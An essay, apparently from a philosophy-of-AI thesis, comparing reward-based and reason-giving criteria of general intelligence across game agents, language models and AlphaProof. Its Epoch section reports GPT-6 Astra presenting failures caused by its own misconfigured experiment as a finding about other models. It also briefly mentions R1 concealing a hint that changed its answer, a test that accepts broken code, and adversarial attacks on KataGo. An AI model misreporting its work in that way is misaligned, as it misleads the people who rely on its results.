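François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, thinks measuring skill is a mistake because, with enough training data or built-in knowledge, a system can become arbitrarily good at a fixed task without being able to do anything else. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he therefore measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills. *Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence* (2021), which proposes its own numerical index, quotes his definition of intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The definition accounts for a system's prior knowledge, its experience,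 and how far the new tasks differ from what it has encountered before.

Chollet's idea of generality is also more modest than Legg and Hutter's. He compares *g* to physical fitness. Tests of physical ability would correlate with one another, as intelligence tests do, but that wouldn't mean the human body suits every environment. Human intelligence may be broad in the same limited way.

I infer that the definition ranks a frozen AlphaZero network last among the four systems, because it acquires no skills. The learning algorithms rank higher because they do acquire skills, though slowly. AlphaZero needed tens of millions of games to master chess, while a person learns to play decently from a few hundred.

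The language model's rank depends on what counts as experience. The best models are more efficient than most people on ARC-AGI-3 if only the moves in a new game count, but a child is vastly more efficient if the trillions of words in pretraining count too. This question doesn't arise with Legg and Hutter's formula, which leaves out what an agent learned before the test. That seems right for measuring how general a model is now. Chollet's definition is more useful for predicting what the same training method could do with less data.

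### Measuring generality instead of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, recommend giving up on intelligence and measuring generality alone. They identify three assumptions behind intelligence tests:

- Generality: a system should do well at many tasks.
- Stability: a fixed set of tasks can represent its ability.
- Realism: intelligence is a real property that explains its success.

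They argue that evaluation needs only generality. In their thought experiment, three engineers each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains the robot for all three games, and it becomes versatile. The second trains the robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" but finds nothing that suits all three games, because their demands conflict.

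The thought experiment assumes what it should show. It doesn't rule out a shared athletic ability, which people plainly have, as Chollet's comparison with fitness suggests. Dhar and colleagues' evidence from real models is better. Models that do well on ARC puzzles aren't necessarily preferred on LMArena, a site where users compare answers. This counts against ARC as a guide to usefulness, although popularity with users is an odd standard for generality.

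Their first definition of generality is a model's average performance over a distribution of tasks, Q. This is Legg and Hutter's formula with Q in place of the weights 2^(−K) (inferred). Anyone who measures generality this way has nearly adopted the reward-based criterion, so it is no surprise if the two agree.

Dhar and colleagues then argue that an average isn't enough, since two systems with the same average can fail at quite different tasks. They use the difficulty curve, crediting Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, but calculate the spread differently, as the dispersion of successes around their mean difficulty. With this formula, an agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 gets a generality of about 0.31, and one that solves everything up to difficulty 10 gets about 0.11 (inferred). The second agent scores as less general even though it can do everything the first can and more.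 Under the original formula, both are perfectly general.

### Altered games and a weakness in Go

Game agents have trouble even with small changes to the games they were trained on. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) created simpler versions of Atari games. People had no trouble with them, but the agents' performance dropped sharply across several algorithms and network designs. The researchers conclude that the agents had relied on shortcuts.

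*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse et al., 2024) describes a Pong agent that learned a shortcut, tracking the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. This works as long as the opponent follows the ball. If the opponent stops moving, the game should get easier, but the agent can no longer use the paddle to tell where the ball is.

Superhuman Go programs have a similar weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a leading program trained in much the same way as AlphaZero. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat the opponent. Its main strategy is to let KataGo build a large ring of stones, then surround and capture the ring. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too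 late to save it. Strong human players learned this strategy and used it to beat KataGo unaided.

KataGo's developers added training on such positions, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained opponent, and most of the new attacks were variations on the ring.

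These results apply mainly to frozen systems. MuZero's algorithm could train on the simplified Pong, which a frozen network can't do, and would presumably master it. The reward-based criterion ranks the algorithm higher, which is clearly correct here. The normative criterion ranks the two together, so it doesn't capture a real difference in generality (inferred).

The Go result also gives some support to the normative criterion. A teacher can tell an amateur that a large ring of stones isn't necessarily safe, and the amateur can check for this in the next game. KataGo has no input for such advice and needs many more training games to get the same benefit. A player that can accept reasons is easier to correct, which is useful in any task where the training left something out (inferred).

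### Language models at work

The leading language models have almost no room left to improve on some benchmarks, though they still do in real work. Besides its near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

Epoch AI tested six models on work that its own staff do. The October round had 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get, its own workspace and one attempt. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% of the points on the grading scheme (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand over the task. At 65%, someone still has to find and fix the mistakes, so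 Hong and colleagues count every task as failed.

The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding or data analysis. In one open-ended task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch's style. Epoch had already dropped a simpler chart task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time.

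Newer models did no better against the full standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met it on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. But two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work.

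Freelance work is harder still. The Remote Labor Index compares an agent's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same project, in fields including 3D modeling, architecture, video and audio, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder reports that the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of the 240 projects at launch and on 16.1% about eight months later, in July 2026. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic has since replaced, achieved the 16.1% score.

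Individual users can find the same models astonishing. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asks whether Claude Fable 5.2 is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and answers "almost". From a single prompt, and with no public instructions for the device, it turned a small keyboard with light-up keys into a games console. It also rebuilt a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with notes on 35 works. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game with bells. The model fixed these faults in minutes, but Mollick had to point them out first.

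In both failures, the model didn't examine its own work critically until a person questioned it (inferred), although the models can answer objections well. GPT-6 Astra didn't investigate why a fifth of its runs had returned nothing, and Fable 5.2 didn't detect that a "fun and engaging" course was dull. The normative criterion makes this kind of failure easy to describe because it tests whether a system can subject its own claims and standards to criticism.

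However, models may be worse at tasks that depend on taste just because they have had less useful practice at them, since developers can train a model much more easily on tasks with a checkable answer. This simpler explanation is consistent with the reward-based criterion, and the evidence from Epoch doesn't favour one explanation over the other.

### Whether general intelligence has arrived

In a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that generally intelligent machines already exist. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises their case, and several philosophers reply in the comments. Chen and his co-authors take general intelligence to be the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary but think humans clearly qualify and pocket calculators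 clearly do not. They argue that people judge one another's intelligence from behaviour and conversation, and should judge machines the same way.

Tim Maudlin raises the same lookup-table objection as Block and adds that behaviour is good evidence of intelligence in a person partly because the observer knows a human brain produced it. This is a reasonable point about intelligence, but a table that could do every task would still be perfectly general (inferred).

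Daniel Story finds the commentary inconsistent because it defines general intelligence by what humans can do but rejects the demand for a body as biased towards humans. Humans can control their movements, so this ability should count under the commentary's own definition. Language models are still poor at it, as the robot tests with dishwashers and laundry showed.

Will Conner's objection is closest to the normative criterion. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations. The commentary concedes that current models don't do this as people do, but denies that intelligence requires it. Its example is the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as answering every question correctly but never starting anything itself. Conner considers this argument far too hasty.

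An oracle would be extremely useful, but somebody would have to know what to ask it. Epoch's results suggest that knowing what to ask is a large part of many jobs, since designing an informative experiment mostly means choosing the right question. The results give Conner some support (inferred), although Epoch's staff set the overall task each time.

Elisa Freschi discusses the worry about how much data models need. The commentary's reply is that a chess master who needed ten years to reach a given level is as good a player as one who needed a year. Freschi answers that the gap between a child and a language model is too large for this comparison. Chollet could agree that the two masters are equally skilled and still call the faster learner more intelligent (inferred).

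### How well each criterion fits

The reward-based criterion fits the evidence better in two of the three disputed comparisons (inferred). MuZero's algorithm has learned dozens of games, but each network it produced plays only one. Language models do a far wider range of things than either the algorithm or its networks. Both facts match the order in the table.

But the reward-based criterion has an advantage in this comparison, because gaining reward in many environments is almost the same thing as succeeding at many tasks. Its most distinctive feature is the extra weight it gives to simple environments, which the evidence from work does little to support. Tasks such as designing a chart for Epoch or modelling a building take very long descriptions, so they would hardly affect the score. Weighting tasks by how often people need them would fit everyday generality better, but the measure would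 no longer be universal.

The normative criterion does worst on Fenoglio's reading, because a yes-or-no status can't predict a difference of degree, such as the 17 points between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Fenoglio could reply that the status isn't meant to predict what a system can do, but Negarestani and Wolfendale can't, because they offer their criterion as an account of general intelligence.

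The criterion matches observed generality much better on Leighton's and Wolfendale's readings. It places language models above game agents and below people, as Epoch's tests do. The five conditions can also be met to different degrees, so they could in principle predict how general different models are. No study seems to have measured both the conditions and generality in the same models (inferred).

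Differences in training data make this comparison harder to interpret. Each AlphaZero network was trained on one game, while a language model learns from a large share of everything people have written. The language model's breadth may come from that text, in which case neither its pursuit of reward nor its handling of reasons would explain much of it. A fair comparison would use systems trained on the same data. Two earlier results come close, because they vary how much a model reasons in writing without changing its weights, but they disagree. GPT-4 explored slot machines well only when it reasoned step by step, while GPT-6 Astra did extremely well on ARC-AGI-3 with its reasoning effort set to "none". Written reasoning is also only part of what the normative criterion requires.

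Most benchmarks are also biased because they use language, so a system that can't read fails every question, whatever else it can do. This makes language models look more general than game agents and favours the normative criterion, which also requires something like language.

Tasks that depend less on language are therefore especially valuable. One is Slay the Spire, a deck-building strategy video game. The cards have text, but a player has to plan far ahead and click on the right things for a long time without help. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty. At the highest difficulty it wins 17%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players.

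The game is nearly a decade old and the models' training data included a lot about it, so Epoch tried the sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's highest difficulty, which is easier than the original's, while top players win about 95%. Astra's play evidently doesn't depend only on training data about the original. It could play a game that was largely new to it, whereas a frozen Atari agent can fail when its own game gets simpler.

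Slay the Spire, ARC-AGI-3 and the robot tests give no points for explaining one's actions. Language models have some ability in all of them, so their generality isn't just an effect of testing them in language. This supports the high rank that the reward-based criterion gives them, and it counts against any reading of the normative criterion that ranks them equal to AlphaZero (inferred).

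## Whether reason-giving can be explained as reward maximization

The reward-based and normative criteria may be compatible. If agents learn to give and ask for reasons because it earns them reward, then a broad enough measure of reward already counts this ability, as Legg and Hutter argued about understanding. But people also choose rewards for reasons and can criticise those choices, so reward may depend on reason-giving rather than explain it.

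### The "reward is enough" hypothesis

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) argues that intelligence and all its abilities serve the maximisation of reward. Its example is a squirrel whose only reward is less hunger. To eat well, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about the location, so memory and deception don't need separate rewards.

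Silver and colleagues think that an agent in a rich enough environment would learn language even if it were rewarded for something else. This is a stronger claim than that a suitable reward can produce any behaviour, as when a trainer rewards a program for every grammatical sentence. They imagine an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help and eventually run a pebble company.

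They treat social intelligence the same way. Other agents are part of the environment, and an agent that can predict and influence them will usually earn more reward. Language is one way to influence them. An agent that understands the word "danger" can avoid harm, and one that can negotiate over food can eat better.

Silver and colleagues' account extends easily to giving reasons (inferred), although they don't discuss it. Suppose one forager tells another that the berries by the river are safe. A listener who asks "how do you know?" will eat fewer poisonous berries, and a speaker who can answer will find more people willing to trade. Withdrawing a refuted claim protects the speaker's reputation. The same rewards favour a speaker who only seems to have good reasons, so the quality of the reasons people give depends on how well listeners check them.

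The paper's main evidence is AlphaZero. Go researchers had studied openings, shape and endgames as separate problems, but AlphaZero became skilled at all of them through a single reward for winning. Since playing Go doesn't involve language, this supports the hypothesis about language only by analogy.

Silver and colleagues also doubted that predicting text would be enough to produce the full range of linguistic abilities, partly because no collection of text covers every new situation. Language models have since learned to converse mainly from text. Reward is therefore not the only way to learn language, although it could still be sufficient.

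### Published objections

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis so vague that it is almost meaningless, because its supporters mostly repeat that known abilities are consistent with it. The criticism is fair in the squirrel's case, because almost anything it does can be described afterwards as serving some reward.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that maximising reward can produce language. They cite experiments in which reward-maximising agents developed their own communication systems, with parts that combined into larger messages. But they object to representing reward as a single number. A speaker may want to persuade a friend to do something without damaging the friendship, and they argue that language this sophisticated is far more likely to come from agents that weigh several objectives separately. They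 add that evolution has one objective, reproduction, but produced animals with many, such as satisfying hunger and thirst and avoiding pain.

Silver and colleagues had already answered that one number can combine several objectives with weights. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a weighted sum rules out some trade-offs and hides information, since an agent that sees only the total has no basis for adapting when the importance of the objectives changes. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) repeats the objection to a single number but warns that richer kinds of reward are hard to design.

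*Reward is not enough* (2022) goes further and rejects reward maximisation as a framework for studying intelligence. It accepts that the framework has worked in a limited class of applications, though that class has grown a great deal since 2022.

### Preferences that no reward captures

Some of the objections can be stated mathematically. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that a designer cannot convey some tasks using a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and action, not on what happened earlier. One such task is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any direction will do.

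The following example has the same structure. An agent writes a two-chapter report and may use British or American spelling, as long as both chapters match. Let British spelling earn a in chapter 1 and c in chapter 2, and let American spelling earn b and d. The two consistent reports must each beat both mixed ones:

a + c > a + d, so c > d

b + d > b + c, so d > c

They can't both be true, so no such reward works. Consistency between claims has the same structure (inferred). A chess player may call an endgame won or drawn, but not both, and a reward that scores each remark separately can't express that rule.

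Memory solves this problem. If the agent's situation in chapter 2 includes the spelling it used in chapter 1, the designer can reward a match.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when a Markov reward can represent a set of preferences. They list five conditions:

1. Completeness: the preferences compare any two outcomes, even if only to call them equally good.
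2. Transitivity: the preferences don't go in circles.
3. Independence: mixing the same third possibility into two options doesn't reverse their order.
4. Continuity: for a best, a middling and a worst outcome, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middling one.
5. Temporal indifference: adding the same first step to two histories scales the difference between them by a fixed factor.

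The spelling example breaks only the last condition. Memory can't fix preferences that break one of the others. For example, a courier firm might want to earn as much as possible while averaging at most one complaint a day. Plan A earns $200 a day with one complaint, and plan B earns $500 with two, so the firm prefers A. If a coin toss closes the firm on half of all days, A averages $100 and half a complaint, while B averages $250 and one complaint. B is now within the limit, so the firm prefers it. Under any reward, closing on half the days would halve the difference between the plans without reversing it.

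Some norms of reason-giving probably break the continuity condition (inferred). Suppose a speaker puts honesty before persuasiveness and won't accept even a tiny added chance of lying in order to be more persuasive. Vamplew and colleagues point out that no single number can represent such a strict priority. A very large penalty for lying would come close, though, so this limit may not matter much in practice.

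Abel and colleagues describe a related problem, in which no reward can distinguish two policies because they differ only in a situation the agent never reaches. Similarly, no reward can distinguish a speaker who could defend a claim from one who couldn't if nobody challenges them. Legg and Hutter's measure avoids this problem because it covers every environment, including those in which someone challenges the speaker.

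These proofs don't refute *Reward is enough*. They concern whether rewards can express every goal, while the paper's hypothesis is that pursuing almost any reward in a rich world will produce intelligence. If that is right, an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles in such a world would become intelligent, even if no reward could express the courier firm's goal.

### The rule-following argument

Inferentialists have a different reply, which would apply even if rewards could express every preference. It comes from Wittgenstein's work on rules, and the version here is a reconstruction:

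1. Every record of rewards is finite. A pupil may have earned a star for each of a thousand additions, all with numbers below 57.
2. Many rules fit that record. Ordinary addition does. So does a rule that the philosopher Saul Kripke invented, which gives the normal sum for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5.
3. The record therefore doesn't settle whether the right answer to 68 + 57 is 125 or 5.
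4. The pupil's habits don't settle it either, because a habit of forgetting to carry the one would be a mistake.
5. Perhaps the right answer is whichever one would earn a star. But teachers sometimes award stars wrongly, and nobody can call a star wrong without a standard other than stars.
6. People can ask for reasons for that standard as well. Reward therefore can't explain what makes an answer correct, because people need reasons to decide what to reward.

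The fourth step follows Brandom's criticism of "regularism", which Sambrotta uses against language models. Regularism is the view that following a rule is just behaving regularly, which implies that regular behavior cannot be mistaken.

A defender of the reward-based explanation could answer the third step with Occam's razor, since ordinary addition is the simpler rule. This explains why a learner would settle on addition, but simplicity doesn't make a rule correct. Many income taxes use a formula that changes above a threshold, and a clerk who applied the below-threshold formula to everyone because it was simpler would get some bills wrong.

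The fifth step is harder to answer. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever its code passes a test, then discovers that the test accepts broken code and changes the test. A defender of the reward-based explanation can say that she changed it because broken software costs money, and money is another reward. Each correction would then be explained by a further reward, perhaps ending in pleasure or survival.

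That view is coherent, but nobody who holds it can call the last reward in the chain a mistake. Yet people argue about whether pleasure is worth pursuing, and some change how they live as a result. Negarestani and Wolfendale, unlike Bostrom, count having such arguments as part of intelligence.

### Whether the argument also excludes people

The rule-following argument also applies to children, who hear only a finite amount of praise and correction. If finite training can't give a model a rule to follow, it isn't clear how it gives one to a child.

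Sellars offers a solution in "Language as Thought and as Communication" (1969), where he distinguishes what ought to be the case from what someone ought to do. For example, a clock ought to chime on the quarter hour. This means that the clockmaker ought to build and repair the clock so that it chimes on time, not that the clock has a duty or any idea of what an hour is.

At first, a small child is in much the same position as the clock. Children ought to say "red" when they see red things and not when they see green ones, and their parents ought to bring this about. The parents already understand the rule, so the record of praise doesn't have to contain it. Later the child can correct other children, and eventually perhaps the parents.

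The same account allows developers to hold the norms for a model (inferred), so finite training doesn't exclude models. The test is whether a model can take over the trainer's role, as a child does. A model that grades answers using a marking scheme has taken over a small part of that role, much less than someone who asks whether the scheme is any good.

Sambrotta objects that developers only calibrate a model. This objection concerns how people treat learners, which matters more for a learner's status than for its capacities. Sellars's distinction doesn't explain where the first trainers came from, but reward, in the form of natural selection, could be part of the explanation.

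### Training on human preferences

Three existing kinds of training combine reward with reasons, and they differ in what earns the reward. In training on human preferences, a response earns reward for being the kind that people prefer. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, give the quantity that the reward model learns to make small:

−ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

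Here x is the prompt, y₁ is the response a person preferred, y₂ is the one they rejected, and r is the reward model's score. The function σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, σ is about 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13, so training changes the scores much more in that case.

The formula records which response a person preferred but not why. It makes no distinction between choosing an explanation because its argument is sound and choosing it because it sounds confident or agrees with the person's views (inferred). Reason-giving therefore improves only as far as the people comparing responses notice good reasons and care about them. Wu's swap experiment, in which people often justified choices they hadn't made, suggests that this is an unreliable basis for improvement.

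Arai and Tsugawa are more optimistic. They propose a consensus-based theory of truth for language models and treat human feedback as one way norms enter a model. Feedback does bring in people's norms, but a majority can prefer a bad argument, and an inferentialist needs to be able to say that the majority is wrong.

### DeepSeek-R1

The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 is an example of training in which most of the reward is for correct answers. Its developers first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, directly from a base model, without human examples of good reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that R1-Zero was rewarded for answers that passed an automatic check and for putting its reasoning in the required format.

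According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1-Zero became strong at reasoning, but its written reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. The developers fixed this in R1 by training it on thousands of examples of conversational, human-like thinking and rewarding it for keeping to one language. They then trained the model on about 800,000 selected samples. A final round of reinforcement learning added rewards for responses that people prefer.

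The reward for correct answers therefore improved R1-Zero's answers and the reasoning that produced them, but it didn't make the reasoning easier for people to follow. This is unsurprising, since R1-Zero received no reward for being understood (inferred). A mathematician's private notes can be illegible and still lead to a correct proof. But the normative criterion is about reasons that others can examine, and R1 needed human examples and further rewards to provide those. In Anthropic's test, even R1 usually didn't mention the hint that had changed its answer.

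A supporter of Silver and colleagues could answer that readable reasons would have earned reward if R1-Zero's environment had included someone who had to understand the reasoning before acting on it. That is plausible and worth testing, but R1-Zero had also learned its languages from human text before it earned any reward.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof comes closest to making reasons the source of reward. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes the system, which applies AlphaZero's method to proofs in Lean. The game position is what remains to be proved, a move is a step in the proof, and the program wins when nothing is left to prove.

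AlphaProof needed far more problems than people had written in Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that a language model translated about a million ordinary mathematics problems into Lean, and that the main training used 80 million formal problems. For a very hard problem, AlphaProof can also train during the test by working on many variants of that problem and learning from those it solves. In 2024, AlphaProof and a geometry program together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a result that Google DeepMind (2024) equated with a silver medal.

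AlphaProof is the best example so far of reward producing good reasons. Lean checks every step of its proofs, so it can't earn its reward with a bad argument, as R1 can when its answer is correct. Reward therefore improves AlphaProof's reason-giving, at least in the sense that it learns to produce steps that follow from one another.

The success is still narrow. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* says Lean's checking completely eliminates specious reasoning, but Lean checks only the proof. If the translation into Lean changes the meaning of a problem, AlphaProof can produce a valid proof of the wrong statement (inferred). AlphaProof also can't explain its proof to someone who doesn't follow it, or discuss whether the theorem was worth proving. People wrote Lean's rules, and AlphaProof can't question them any more than AlphaZero can question the rules of chess.

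Newer systems combine formal proof with ordinary language. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes Aristotle, which adds informal reasoning to a search for formal proofs and reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad problems. Two other systems solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for university students. A system that can prove a theorem and discuss the proof would meet more of the five conditions than AlphaProof or R1-Zero, but the Lean checker rewards only the proof.

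### Appropriateness instead of reward

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), many of them also at Google DeepMind, think that reward is the wrong place to start even for explaining people. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* models a person as something like a language model that has already absorbed a culture. The person acts by completing a pattern, which amounts to asking what someone like them does in a situation like this.

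In their example, Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana. The likely completion is that she eats the apple. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, the likely completion is that she eats the banana. The model doesn't need a number for how much Alice values apples or Bob's friendship.

Norms come from sanctions, which include frowns and gossip as well as prison. Leibo and colleagues distinguish sanctions from rewards because sanctions also show bystanders what is acceptable and often apply to a role, such as pedestrian or senator, more than to an individual. On this account, weighing consequences and choosing the best option is one norm among others, and economists follow it partly because journals reject papers that don't.

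Leibo and colleagues also discuss the Hadza, an East African people whose expert bow makers didn't know about some of the trade-offs in bow design. Many justified their choices by saying that the elders had taught them that way. Leibo and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that skill comes from calculating consequences. On Brandom's account, the appeal to the elders is also a good answer to "why?", because a speaker can be entitled to a claim by relying on trustworthy people (inferred).

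Leibo and colleagues' claim that their theory is simpler than one based on reward is doubtful. They argue that it needs pattern completion but no separate list of preferences. However, it can omit the list only because it starts with a network that has learned from an entire culture. They admit that the theory explains less about how culture began, which Silver and colleagues at least try to account for.

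If a community's sanctions determine what counts as rational, as the theory holds, it is also hard to say that the whole community reasons badly. Leibo and colleagues accept that standards of reasoning vary between cultures and change over time. An inferentialist would add that some changes are improvements, and that people can give reasons for thinking so.

The account fits language models much better than it fits AlphaZero. An earlier paper, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), discusses a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone. Researchers once expected writing a reward for this to be very difficult, but a language model can already predict that somebody probably wants the phone. The paper also contrasts powerful systems with those that emerged from reinforcement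 learning. That contrast was reasonable in 2024 but is less accurate now that reinforcement learning is a larger part of training.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Silver and colleagues ask how an ability could arise, while the rule-following argument concerns what makes a use of that ability correct, so the two sides are partly answering different questions. Even if reward produced every reason-giver on Earth, that would not settle which reasons are good. For example, AlphaProof learned to write proofs through reward, but logic determines whether a proof is valid. In this sense, neither criterion includes the other (inferred).

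The two kinds of criteria also measure different things. Reward-based criteria are mainly about the learner, and a good learner starts badly and improves. Normative criteria are about giving reasons, a learned skill that someone can use even if they never learn anything else. AlphaProof's learning algorithm can spend days improving at a single problem, which is impressive by reward-based criteria. Normative criteria apply only to the finished proof and what the system can say about it.

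The pebble collector illustrates the disagreement about ends. It might listen to an argument that pebbles are worthless if listening helped it collect more of them, but the argument could never persuade it to stop, as it might persuade a person. A defender of the reward-maximization hypothesis can always reply that the person was pursuing something else all along, such as satisfaction. But if every change of mind counts as the pursuit of some hidden reward, the hypothesis becomes as empty as TechTalks complained it was.

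The last difference is between abilities a system develops itself and those it gets from human data. AlphaZero learned chess from the rules. R1-Zero and AlphaProof learned a great deal from reward, but R1-Zero began with human text and AlphaProof with human mathematics. None of these systems shows that reward alone can produce the practice of giving and asking for reasons. A direct test would start a group of agents with random weights and no human text, in a world where cooperation increases reward and false reports reduce it. The agents would probably develop signals, as agents have in the experiments that Vamplew and colleagues cite, but the more interesting result would be if they began to ask one another for reasons.
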